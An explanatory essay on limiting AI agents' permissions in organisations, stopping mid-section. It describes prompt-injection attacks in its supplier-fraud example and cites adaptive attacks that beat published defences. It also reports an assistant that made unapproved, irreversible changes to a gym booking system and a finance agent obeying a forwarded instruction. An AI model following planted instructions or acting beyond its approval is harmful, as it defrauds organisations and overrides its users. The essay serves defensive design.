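# Separating read from write permissions, and internal from externally reachable AI agents, in organisations

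## Agents, permissions and messages from outside

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by "using tools in a loop", a phrase Willison (2025) noted down at an Anthropic workshop. The agent chooses each step based on what it has read so far. Organisations now connect agents to their mail, customer records, databases and code. An agent with that much access can do harm if it follows instructions from an unauthorised person or misunderstands a legitimate request. Two separations limit the damage. One lets agents read systems without being able to change them. The other keeps agents that receive messages from outside the organisation away from its internal systems.

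### How an agent acts on a company's systems

The model inside an agent produces only text. It acts through tools, which are functions the agent may call, such as searching tickets, running a database query or sending mail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The host software shows the model a list of tool definitions, and the model writes a structured call that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another call or a final answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The request turns into a mail search,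 some retrievals and a write to local storage, in an order that no programmer fixed in advance.

A call to a protected system succeeds only if the system accepts the agent's credential, the key or token that proves who is acting. Each credential has a scope, which lists the operations and resources it allows. One token might allow an agent to search the ticket system but not close tickets, while another might allow everything. Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which decides whether that requester may do this particular thing, on behalf of this person and for this task. A valid token authenticates the agent but does not necessarily authorize the request.

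OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the invoices keep moving. The vendor may be approved and the amount may be within the limit, but a renewal is a new contract, and nobody asked the agent to enter into one. An employee would recognise the commitment and refer it to someone more senior. Conventional payment software would stop because its rules do not cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription serves its task and go ahead with the payment.

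### Why a message can take over an agent

A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, tool results and its own earlier reasoning as one sequence of text. Developers use role tags to mark the parts. The tag for tool output, for instance, should mean that the model can use the text as information but must never follow instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish roles by these tags. They trained small classifiers on models' internal activations to detect which role a model assigns to a passage, and found that the passage's writing style had more influence than its tag. Models represent text that reads like a user's request as a user's request, even when the tag marks it as a web page. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attackers succeeded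 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least confusion and 70% of the time where they measured the most.

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does.

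In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security staff not to assume that prompt injection can be fixed the way SQL injection can. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and a poorly written program runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the user's input as a command. This works because a database treats commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to rank instructions above data, or mark the data for it, but neither method changes how the underlying technology works. David C thinks the problem may never be completely fixed.

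Developers also cannot simply train models to ignore every instruction they come across, because agents need some of them. A tool's documentation is a set of instructions from outside, and an agent that ignored it could not use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues add the case of an agent that is summarising a bug report, sees that the bug depends on a second one, and summarises both, which would probably please the user. They argue that this differs from an attack in where the prompting text came from and how far it moved the agent from its task, but current agents have no dependable way to establish where the text came from.

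### Least privilege and the confused deputy

If the model cannot reliably tell whose text it is reading, the remaining option is to limit what it can do. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the rule for this, the principle of least privilege, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Each program and user should have only the access that the job requires. Their first reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the list of programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

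The rule applies to reading data as well as changing it. In one of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples, an airline lets its reservation clerks make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names they can supply, but does not let them print the list of everyone on a flight. Saltzer and Schroeder also treated releasing information and modifying it as separate kinds of violation, because an intruder can do either without the other.

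The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a booking terminal, because an agent's job changes with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs to open that page and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs no write access. A developer could not have set the right permissions in advance, because they depend on what the user asks for each time.

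Least privilege also leaves a gap, which Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates with a case from the timesharing company Tymshare in the 1970s. A compiler had a licence to write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which was valid, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records, so the user did not need to steal a password or bypass a check.

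A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", because it had some authority from the company and some from the user. It could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. He favoured giving a program its authority together with the name of the thing to act on, so that a user who could not write to the billing file could not give the compiler permission to write to it.

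The same thing can happen to an agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems with several agents, defines the threat with the words "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a fuller scenario. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every recorded action.

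David C thinks the confused deputy problem is worse in one respect with language models, because engineers could repair a classical confused deputy but a language model is "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that the model will be confused and to ask what an attacker could then reach through it. If that access would be intolerable, the task may not suit a language model.

### A company and a supplier's message

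A company might give one agent credentials for its support inbox, customer database, billing system and code repository because that is the quickest way to set it up. Anyone can write to the inbox, and a message arrives in the name of a regular supplier. In the visible text, the sender says the supplier has changed banks and asks the company to use the new bank details. Further down, in type a person would not notice, the sender instructs the agent to enter the new account in the billing system at once and attach an extract of the customer database to its reply.

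The agent opens the message with an ordinary mail-reading call, which puts the hidden lines in the same text as the company's own instructions. If the agent follows the hidden lines, it uses the billing tool to replace the supplier's bank account on file with the attacker's, then the database tool to retrieve the customer list, and then the mail tool to send the list to the attacker. Each system accepts the call because the agent's credential is valid.

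This was possible because the agent could both change things and receive messages from strangers. Separating read from write permissions addresses the first condition, and separating internal from externally reachable agents addresses the second.

A read operation returns data and is meant to leave the system unchanged, while a write operation creates, changes, deletes or sends something. An agent is read-only if its credentials permit only read operations, and read-write otherwise. An agent is externally reachable if people outside the organisation can send it messages, and internal-only if only staff and internal systems can address it directly. Ordinary agents exist in all four combinations of these properties.

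| | Read-only | Read-write |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-only | Searches the code repository and explains faults to engineers | Resets passwords and handles access requests for staff |
| Externally reachable | Reads the support inbox and shows staff a summary of the day's messages | Answers customers, corrects their addresses and issues refunds |

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for information and media, includes examples that closely match the top row. One is a software agent that can search and read any file to diagnose a problem but has no write access. Another is the internal ticketing agent of Dayos, an automation company, which handles the simplest 60% of the firm's IT requests without an engineer.

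IMDA's treatment of risk also supports keeping the two properties separate. It lists read versus write access among the factors that determine how severe a failure would be, and exposure to outside systems among those that determine how likely one is. A company can therefore change either property without changing the other. For example, if it removes the support agent's power to issue refunds, strangers can still write to the agent.

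Under these definitions, sending a message counts as a write, so a chat agent that replies to customers is not strictly read-only, even if it never alters a record. Read-only access also does not guarantee that data stays inside the organisation, because data can leave by any outbound channel. For example, a web request looks like reading, but it sends data out if its URL contains a customer's name. An "internal-only" agent can receive messages only from inside the organisation, but it may still read documents written by outsiders.

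In the example, read-only access to billing would have protected the supplier's account details, but not the customer list if the agent could still send mail. An inbox agent with no credentials for billing or the database could not have followed either of the hidden instructions. But a genuine change of bank details would then need another route into the billing system, and anything sent by that route would still have originated in a message from outside.

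### Attacks and mistakes

The supplier's message would be dangerous even without the hidden text, because the visible part is a fraud that also works on human clerks. An agent that accepted the false statement would be doing its normal job of updating a supplier's details on request. The attacker would have led it into a bad judgement, but strictly speaking this is not prompt injection, since no planted instruction has displaced the user's.

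Agents also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not reverse. IMDA lists erroneous actions, such as making an appointment for the wrong date, separately from the breaches that attackers cause.

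Removing an agent's write access prevents unwanted changes, whether they would come from an attack or a mistake. Keeping outsiders' messages away from agents with internal access protects mainly against attacks, because a staff-only agent with broad write access can still delete the wrong records by mistake. OpenAI asks companies to plan for both attacks and mistakes by identifying the independent boundary that limits the outcome when an agent is "mistaken or manipulated".

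Designers disagree on where that boundary belongs. Their answers fall into four positions that differ mainly in emphasis, and many organisations combine them. For example, the six agencies' guidance recommends minimal permissions, separate agents for separate functions and human approval.

1. The boundary belongs between operations: agents may read, and every change takes a separate path with its own check.
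2. The boundary belongs between agents: one that outsiders can reach holds no internal access, in line with a rule David C endorses, that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges.
3. The boundary belongs between data flows inside one agent: the agent keeps its access, while rules outside the model label data by origin and keep outside data from steering what the agent does, as in the research designs CaMeL and FIDES.
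4. The boundary belongs between tasks: an agent holds very little by default and receives further permissions for a limited time as the work calls for them, an approach that *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) develops on the ground that no fixed set of permissions can fit a general-purpose agent.

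## First position: agents read, and changes take a separate path

Much of the work that organisations give to agents is finding things out. An agent that traces a software fault, looks up a refund rule or summarises a day's support messages needs to see records but not change them. Designers who draw the boundary between reading and writing start from jobs like these, and give the agent read permissions but no write permissions. If a task requires a change, the agent proposes it, and a separate process checks the proposal and carries it out.

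Withholding a permission protects a system even if nobody has worked out what went wrong. An agent with no way to delete a customer record won't delete one, whatever it has read or misunderstood. By contrast, a filter against prompt injection has to detect the attack, and a well-trained model has to interpret the request correctly. OpenAI advises companies to look at an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. For a read-only agent, that outcome may include a leak but not a changed record. Investigations are also easier, because staff can rule out every agent that couldn't have made the change.

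Companies could stop there and use agents only as advisers. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) gives the reasons for adding a path for changes. GitHub, a service where developers store code and review each other's work, wanted agents that could file bug reports and propose fixes. Banning writes would have prevented that automation, requiring manual approval for everything would have created a bottleneck, and granting broad write access would have let injected instructions do serious damage.

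### Tool lists and their labels

An organisation can enforce the split between reading and writing in the list of tools it shows the agent, in the agent's credential, or in the system that receives the call. Restricting the tool list takes the least work. If the host software offers a tool for searching invoices but none for editing them, the model has no definition to use in writing an editing call. GitHub's *Security Architecture* includes such a list for a coding agent. The agent may read issues (bug reports and requests), list past changes and search the code, but the software blocks the tools for deleting a repository or changing its protection rules.

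Leaving a tool off the list doesn't quite forbid it, because a call is only text and a model can write the name of a tool it hasn't been shown. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) treats hiding a tool and forbidding it as separate decisions. The software it describes runs agents on a user's own machine. One setting determines which tools the model sees, and a permission check then runs on every call and refuses unknown tools and malformed requests.

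Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to other systems. A company might run an MCP server in front of its ticket system. The host software, acting as the client, requests a list of the server's tools and passes the model's calls to the server. The current version of the standard, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows a server to vary this list according to the scopes of the caller's credential, so it can hide the tools for writing from a caller with a read-only token.

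MCP also lets the server attach labels to each tool. Three of them bear on the split between reading and writing:

| Label | What it tells the client | Default if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified | False: the tool may write |
| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | True |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside entities, such as websites, or with a closed set of data | True |

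The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in March how client software can use these labels. A client might run a read-only tool without asking the user, but show a warning before running a destructive one. The open-world label also matters after the call, because the tool's output may contain untrusted content. A web search, for example, is read-only because it changes nothing, but it is also open-world and can bring a stranger's instructions into the agent's context.

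The labels are hints, and the standard requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Many servers also omit the labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. The maintainers recommend relying on network controls, sandboxes and other deterministic measures for actual guarantees. The closest thing they found in production to filtering tools by label was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on.

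A careful list of permitted tools can also fail to restrict an agent if one of the tools is general-purpose. An agent with a shell can run any command, so it can write files or contact other systems even if nobody gave it a specific tool for either.

### Credentials and rules at the system

A read-only credential is enforced outside the agent's software. A billing system, for example, rejects an agent's edit if the agent's token only permits reading. For a database, an administrator can create a role that can run queries but not update or delete rows. The administrator can also connect the agent to a read replica, a copy that accepts changes only from the main database.

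A read-only token prevents an agent from making changes, however badly an attacker has misled it, provided the agent can't get hold of a stronger credential. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an automated action on GitHub Actions, the service on which GitHub's agents run, shares one trust domain by default. A misbehaving agent could therefore read authentication secrets, interfere with MCP servers and contact any host on the internet. If those secrets include a read-write token, the agent could use it to make changes.

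Agents' permissions also tend to widen over time. In July 2026 Microsoft described a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than the fix requires. Microsoft advises using different roles, or different tools, for reading and writing when a job includes both gathering evidence and repairing faults. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, adds that teams often widen an agent's permissions after an access-denied error without asking whether the agent should have been attempting that action. AWS recommends permission boundaries, which cap what a role can do even if somebody later attaches a broader policy to it.

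A permission's name can suggest more or less access than the permission gives. GitHub's `id-token: write` lets an automated job request a short-lived token for signing in to a cloud provider such as AWS, but doesn't let it change anything in the repository. The role the cloud provider assigns determines what the job can do there, so an agent with read-only access to the code could still have write access to the servers that run it.

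Rules in the system itself can catch a call that the other two measures let through. Microsoft wants every downstream service to recheck the role and scope on each call, because a service that relies on the agent's software for this check becomes the weakest point. Such rules can also depend on the content of a change, which a scope usually can't. A billing system might accept refunds up to a set amount and hold larger ones.

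OpenAI's example from August 2026 combines these measures. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository, which contains planted instructions to install an unapproved dependency and disable a security test. The company lets the agent read the code, run approved tests and submit a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. The agent is not allowed to merge the change into the main code, and the repository's policies block the unsafe parts. If the agent follows the planted instructions, it may waste people's time or propose something harmful, but nothing reaches production.

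An instruction in the prompt, such as "never change billing data", offers much less protection, because it depends on the model obeying it. Microsoft lists relying on such instructions as a common mistake. A tool list restricts a misled model only if the surrounding software enforces it, and products differ on this. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code checked an agent's declared tools at the start of a session and rejected calls to any others. Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro had little or no enforcement of that kind. The same line in a configuration file could therefore restrict an agent in one product but not in another. Credentials and system rules don't depend on the agent's software, because the receiving system enforces them.

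### Permissions between reading and full control

OpenAI's coding agent does write, strictly speaking, because opening a draft pull request creates something, but it cannot put its change into effect. Designers often need levels of permission like this between reading and full control, and two research designs from 2026 define them differently.

Madatha assigns each agent to one of five tiers according to its role. A "readonly" agent explores and reviews, and has search tools but no shell. A "scribe", which might maintain documentation, can also write, but only in folders listed in its definition. "Operations" agents handle deployment and "specialist" agents write code, and both can edit files and run shell commands. An "orchestrator", which coordinates the others, has unrestricted tools. The software checks these limits when someone installs an agent. If the agent's definition includes a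 tool above its tier, the software reports an error and doesn't install the agent in the developer's editor.

Jin and colleagues set an agent's permissions according to the mode it is working in. In "read-only" mode, the software denies every tool that can change something. In "workspace-write" mode, it allows controlled edits to the project's files, asks the user before broad shell or network actions, and denies destructive commands. "Full-access" mode permits ordinary operations but keeps checks on the riskiest. In "plan" mode, which is meant for deliberation, the agent can inspect things safely but can't write to files or to its own long-term memory. A user could let an agent plan in one mode and then switch it to another for the work, which comes close to setting permissions for each task.

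Neither paper measures whether its tiers reduce harm. Madatha broke the rules to confirm that the checks fired, and Jin and colleagues describe an architecture and disclaim any formal guarantee of safety. Madatha also surveyed 10,008 public repositories and found that fewer than 1% of the agent configuration files declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of ordinary automation workflows. Madatha calls this result only indicative, because the program that searched for declarations was fragile and found just 31 genuine ones. Some projects may also have set limits elsewhere, such as in their credentials, where the survey would miss them.

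### How a proposal becomes a change

GitHub uses the full design in Agentic Workflows, a feature that starts an agent in response to events such as a new issue. In November 2026, *Safe Outputs*, GitHub's documentation for the write path, still described an agent that has no write permissions and relies on separate jobs to carry out its requests.

Suppose a developer wants an agent to sort new bug reports, and a stranger opens an issue in a public repository. The software first strips control characters from the text, removes links to unapproved sites and cuts anything over half a megabyte. An instruction in plain English would get through, so the design can't depend on these filters. The agent then starts in an isolated container with a read-only token, and its web traffic goes through a proxy that permits only listed domains.

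The agent reads the issue, searches the code and decides to add a label and a comment. It has a tool for each, but calling them changes nothing on GitHub. A small server next to the agent checks that each call has the required fields in the right format, then appends the call to a file as a line of structured data. The agent receives an identifier, which confirms only that the server has recorded the request.

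When the agent finishes, its job ends and the file goes into storage that GitHub manages. GitHub's specification forbids sending the requests any other way, including over network connections or through shared file systems. The process that holds the write credential therefore never communicates directly with the agent. It receives a list of requests in a known format, which ordinary code can inspect.

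A detection job checks the list before any changes are made. It runs a second AI agent, also without write permission, that is told to look for leaked passwords, malicious code and breaches of policy. Developers can add conventional security scanners. The agent returns a pass or a fail, and a fail ends the whole run. Because this agent is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have influenced, an attack that fooled the first agent might fool it too, so it makes more sense as an extra safeguard than as the main one.

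The main barrier is the job that makes the changes. By default, it creates at most one issue and one comment per run and accepts at most five requests to add labels. A developer can set the labels to attach and a prefix for every title. Unless the developer configures it otherwise, the job posts comments only on the issue that started the run, even if the agent supplies a different issue number. This rule stops the agent from making the kind of choice the user had in Hardy's compiler case, where the user could name the file that the compiler would overwrite.

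If a request passes, the job carries it out with its own credential, which should cover only that type of change. For example, a job that creates issues needs no permissions on pull requests. The job rejects invalid requests and does not try to repair them. A failed change stops any changes that depend on it, but doesn't reverse those already made.

GitHub has extended the same path to outside ticket systems such as Jira and Linear, again keeping their credentials away from the agent. The pattern should suit other business systems too, because it needs only a fixed format for each kind of change and a program that can check it.

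These checks work well for the form, quantity and destination of changes, but poorly for whether a change is sensible. GitHub's specification acknowledges that an agent may still produce legitimate-looking but inappropriate content within its limits. The separate path also doesn't always include a person. Depending on the configuration, GitHub's jobs can publish content or merge pull requests automatically, although merging is still experimental. A developer who switches on automatic merging gives much of the decision back to the agent, subject to any remaining policy checks.

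### How an approval gate works

An approval gate holds an action until a person or an independent rule approves it. Jin and colleagues describe one in which the software allows each call, denies it or asks the user. The software first denies anything its built-in safety checks class as unsafe. In read-only mode, it then denies any tool without a read-only flag, a check that is only as reliable as the flag. Next, it checks the prohibitions for the run, the host application's rules and the current mode's defaults, in that order. The first match decides, so a broad permission can't override a prohibition that comes before it. If nothing matches, the tool's own setting determines whether the software asks the user or goes ahead.

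When the result is "ask", the software requests confirmation through the host application. A refusal goes back to the model as a message, and the agent can try another approach. The July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) supports a similar pause. A tool can answer a call with a request for confirmation, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer attached. The database company Supabase wants to use this before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data. The request comes from the system that would make the change, so confirmation doesn't depend on the agent's host anticipating the danger.

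In Agentao, the gate operates during the agent's run, so the agent can use the result of an approved change in its next step. GitHub's checks come after the run, so the agent can't see the outcome of a change it has requested, though placeholder identifiers let it propose an issue and a comment on that issue together. In return, the checking jobs receive the complete set of proposals, and the write credential never enters the job in which the agent runs. GitHub also offers a staged mode that previews changes without making them, so a team could watch an agent's proposals for a few weeks before allowing any of them.

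The person approving a change needs to see the action itself, including the recipient, amount or account number. The agent's summary isn't enough, because an agent that has misunderstood a request will probably describe it wrongly too. The MCP standard advises clients to show users a tool's inputs before sending them to the server. Microsoft reserves the extra approval for high-impact actions such as deletions, exports and privilege changes, which also keeps requests few enough for people to read.

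### The supplier's message on this path

In the supplier example, the company could let the support agent keep read access to the inbox, the billing system and the customer database, but remove its tools for editing bank details and sending mail. The agent would instead get two tools that record proposals, one for changes to a supplier's details and one for replies.

Suppose the agent opens the message and follows every hidden instruction. It can't enter the new account in the billing system, but it can submit a proposal containing the supplier's number, the new account and a reference to the message. A separate program checks that the supplier exists, the account number has a valid form and the agent has proposed only one such change in this run. The proposal passes every check because the attacker supplied a real account. However, the company requires a person to review all changes of bank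 details, so the program holds the proposal.

An employee sees the old account, the new account and the original message, and calls the supplier on the number already on file. The supplier knows nothing about a new bank, so the employee rejects the change. If the request had been genuine, the program would have made the change with its own billing credential, and the agent would still have had no write access.

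The phone call exposes the fraud. An employee who only compared the proposal with the message would have seen that they matched and might well have approved it. The separate path requires a person to decide, but the quality of the decision depends on the evidence that person consults. The path also gives the company a chance to catch honest mistakes. If the agent had confused two suppliers with similar names, the employee could have spotted the wrong name before anything changed.

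The hidden request for customer data gets further. The agent can retrieve the list with its read-only credential, but it then has to put the extract into a proposed reply. The company could block attachments to outside addresses, and an attentive approver would probably notice a list of customers in a letter to a supplier. But if routine replies go out without review, the agent could paste the names into the text. OpenAI says of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts responses that approval can stop the message, but can't undo the reading or close other routes by which the data might leave. The company would do better to narrow the read permission as well, because an agent that deals with a supplier's bank details doesn't need to see the customer list.

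## Second position: agents that outsiders can reach hold no internal access

A support agent that can only read data can still leak a company's customer list, because an outsider may be directing it. Designers who divide agents by exposure first work out whose text can reach an agent, then give the agent no more access than they would give the least trusted of those people. Agents that need the billing system or the customer database run separately, where text from outsiders can't reach them.

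### Why writing to an agent may be enough to direct it

No available method recognises planted instructions every time, so one agent cannot safely both read strangers' mail and run the billing system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Willison (2025) discusses in *New prompt injection papers*, 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence over many attempts, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

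A model that resists nearly every attack is still a risk, because an attacker can keep trying. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested 22,899 different attack emails on an assistant running on gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with no added defences. The assistant resisted 97.2% of them, and the other 649 succeeded. Willison considers even 99% a failing grade in application security, since a motivated attacker will find an attack that gets through.

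So the cautious assumption is that anyone who can write to an agent can direct it. It follows that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that David C endorses and credits to an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. David C applies the rule to email. A company wouldn't give its privileged tools to a random outsider, so it shouldn't give them to a model that reads random outsiders' email.

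A designer can use this rule without knowing how or when a model will fail. They only need to imagine each of the agent's tools as a button on the company's public website. A button that opens a support ticket would be a nuisance at worst, but one that searches every customer's records would be a data breach, even with a language model in front of it. The rule also allows for people the company knows something about. A customer who has signed in may see their own orders, so an agent talking to that customer may look them up.

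Companies don't always keep internal access away from agents that outsiders can reach. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes how the production releases of Cline, a coding assistant, were compromised in an attack that began with a prompt to the agent sorting its incoming issues. An agent that sorts issues doesn't need any route to the releases.

Dividing agents by exposure doesn't depend on an employee noticing something odd in a proposal, and it makes attacks easier to spot. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. If an agent that only answers product questions tries to call the billing system, somebody should look at what it has been reading.

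### The lethal trifecta

Many agents read untrusted content without putting much at risk. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. This theft requires all three, because the attacker's text tells the agent what to fetch, the agent uses its access to fetch it, and the external channel delivers it to the attacker.

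A single mail tool can supply the whole combination. Willison imagines an attacker emailing instructions for the owner's assistant to forward password-reset emails to the attacker and then delete them from the inbox. GitHub's official MCP server had the same weakness in a less obvious form. An agent using it could read public issues, which an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed their contents. A developer might reasonably want each of these features.

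It is hard to identify every outbound channel, and harder to close them all. Besides making web requests, an agent can send data out by loading an image or offering the user a link to click. Software vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by locking down the route the attacker used. These fixes protect users of that product, but they don't help a company that combines tools from several suppliers in a way none of them has examined. MCP makes such combinations easy to create.

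Willison later pointed out that the trifecta covers only data theft. It does not cover an agent that deletes records on a stranger's instructions without sending any data out.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) fills that gap by also listing the ability to make changes. Meta took the name from a rule for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. The Chromium rule dates from 2019 and tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025) had already compared it to the trifecta in *Chromium Docs*.

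Meta's version says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session, at least until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

That leaves three permitted pairs, and Meta gives a hypothetical agent for each.

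| Pair | Agent | How designers restrict the third property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and holds a user's private details | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned, never ones it built itself |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | The browser runs in a sandbox with no saved logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's request |
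| B and C | An internal coding agent that changes production systems | Software filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it, and people review material that the filter wrongly excluded |

The first pair, A and B, resembles the support agent that reads everything and submits its changes for approval. Dividing agents by exposure uses the other two pairs, giving A and C to the public-facing agent and B and C to the internal one. The Rule of Two is therefore broader than the second position, and a company can follow it without separating its agents.

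The limit applies to each session because planted text can affect the model only while it's in the context window. An agent that has finished reading strangers' mail can therefore start a new session with a fresh context window and take on different access. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously, and a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them.

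Meta also allows some changes of configuration within a session. An agent might start with A and C, researching on the open web, and then give up communication before it opens internal systems. Any planted instructions are still in its context and may affect what it looks up, but it can't send the results to an attacker. Since property C includes changing state, the agent should lose its write access at the same point, or the planted text could still damage internal records. It can't switch back later in the session, because by then it would have private data to leak.

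### Objections to the rule

Meta's original diagram marked all three pairs as "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected to that label for A and C, because an agent that takes in untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. An exception for that pair would have complicated the rule. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a tightly restricted sandbox. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk".

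Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it depends heavily on how "sensitive" is defined. An outward-facing support agent needs some write access to open tickets. A stranger who controls it could flood the queue with false tickets, and whether that counts as harm to a sensitive system depends on how the company uses the queue. The flood would waste an afternoon if staff read the tickets, but if another program issues refunds based on them, the queue is a sensitive system and the agent shouldn't write to it freely.

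Michael Bargury's notes on the *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) raise a different problem with property C. He wondered whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state, and thought this would become crucial for agents with a persistent scratch pad. Suppose an agent reads a planted instruction on Monday and saves it in its notes. On Tuesday it starts a new session, with a fresh context window and access to the customer database, and reads those notes, so the new session gives no protection against the instruction. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief published in June 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, also describes how malicious text can stay in memory and affect decisions long after the original source has gone. Meta's post doesn't settle whether "change state" covers internal state, but to serve the rule's purpose a designer has to treat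 saved notes as a channel between sessions.

Bargury's other question was how an agent that manages a user's inbox, such as Meta's running example Email-Bot, can tell spam from private correspondence. Meta suggests letting it process only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This would help, but a friend can forward a stranger's text, and an attacker can take over a friend's account. The problem is easier for a shared address such as a support inbox, where a company can treat every message as untrusted, than for an employee's own inbox, which mixes trusted and untrusted messages. Bargury was also doubtful about filtering code by author, since most commits (recorded changes to code) carry no signature that proves who wrote them.

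Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a complete defence. An agent that satisfies it can still make mistakes, hold excessive privileges or give a user false information, and a user can confirm a warning without thinking. Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background jobs where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar view. In its brief, it says that externally facing agents are more exposed to untrusted inputs and that avoiding the full trifecta may help in higher-risk uses. It also warns that a restricted agent may be less useful, and that some forms of human approval may create an illusion of oversight because people click through them. The second warning is a reason for companies to prefer separate agents where they can, because the rule relies on human approval when an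 agent has all three properties.

### Two agents with separate access

In the two-agent design, the outward agent deals with everyone outside the organisation. It can read public information, such as product pages, opening hours and the returns policy. Beyond that, it can make only a few calls, each limited to one task, such as opening a ticket or looking up the signed-in customer's own order.

If the order lookup tool accepts a customer number from the model, an attacker can get the model to supply another customer's number. The order system should instead take the customer's identity from the login and return only that customer's orders, whatever the model writes. Hardy favoured much the same remedy for the confused compiler.

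The internal agent does the work that needs the company's systems. It has its own credentials, which the outward agent can't reach. It also has its own memory, because shared memory would let strangers leave messages for it, as in Bargury's example. Its network access is separate too. The outward agent has no connection to the billing server, and the internal agent has no general web access, because that would expose it to more untrusted content and give it more outbound channels.

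Separate credentials are little use if the internal agent obeys the outward one. SecureFlag, a security training company, describes an email-sorting agent that receives a believable message and forwards an instruction to a finance agent. The finance agent trusts other internal agents by default, so it acts on the fraudulent request even though the attacker has no access to it. If designers assume that an outsider may control the outward agent, they have to treat everything it passes on as the outsider's text.

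### Handing over fields instead of sentences

The usual safeguard is to have the outward agent fill in a form instead of writing free text, and to have ordinary software check the form before the internal agent sees it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed schemas between workflow steps because attackers can use free text to smuggle instructions from one step to the next.

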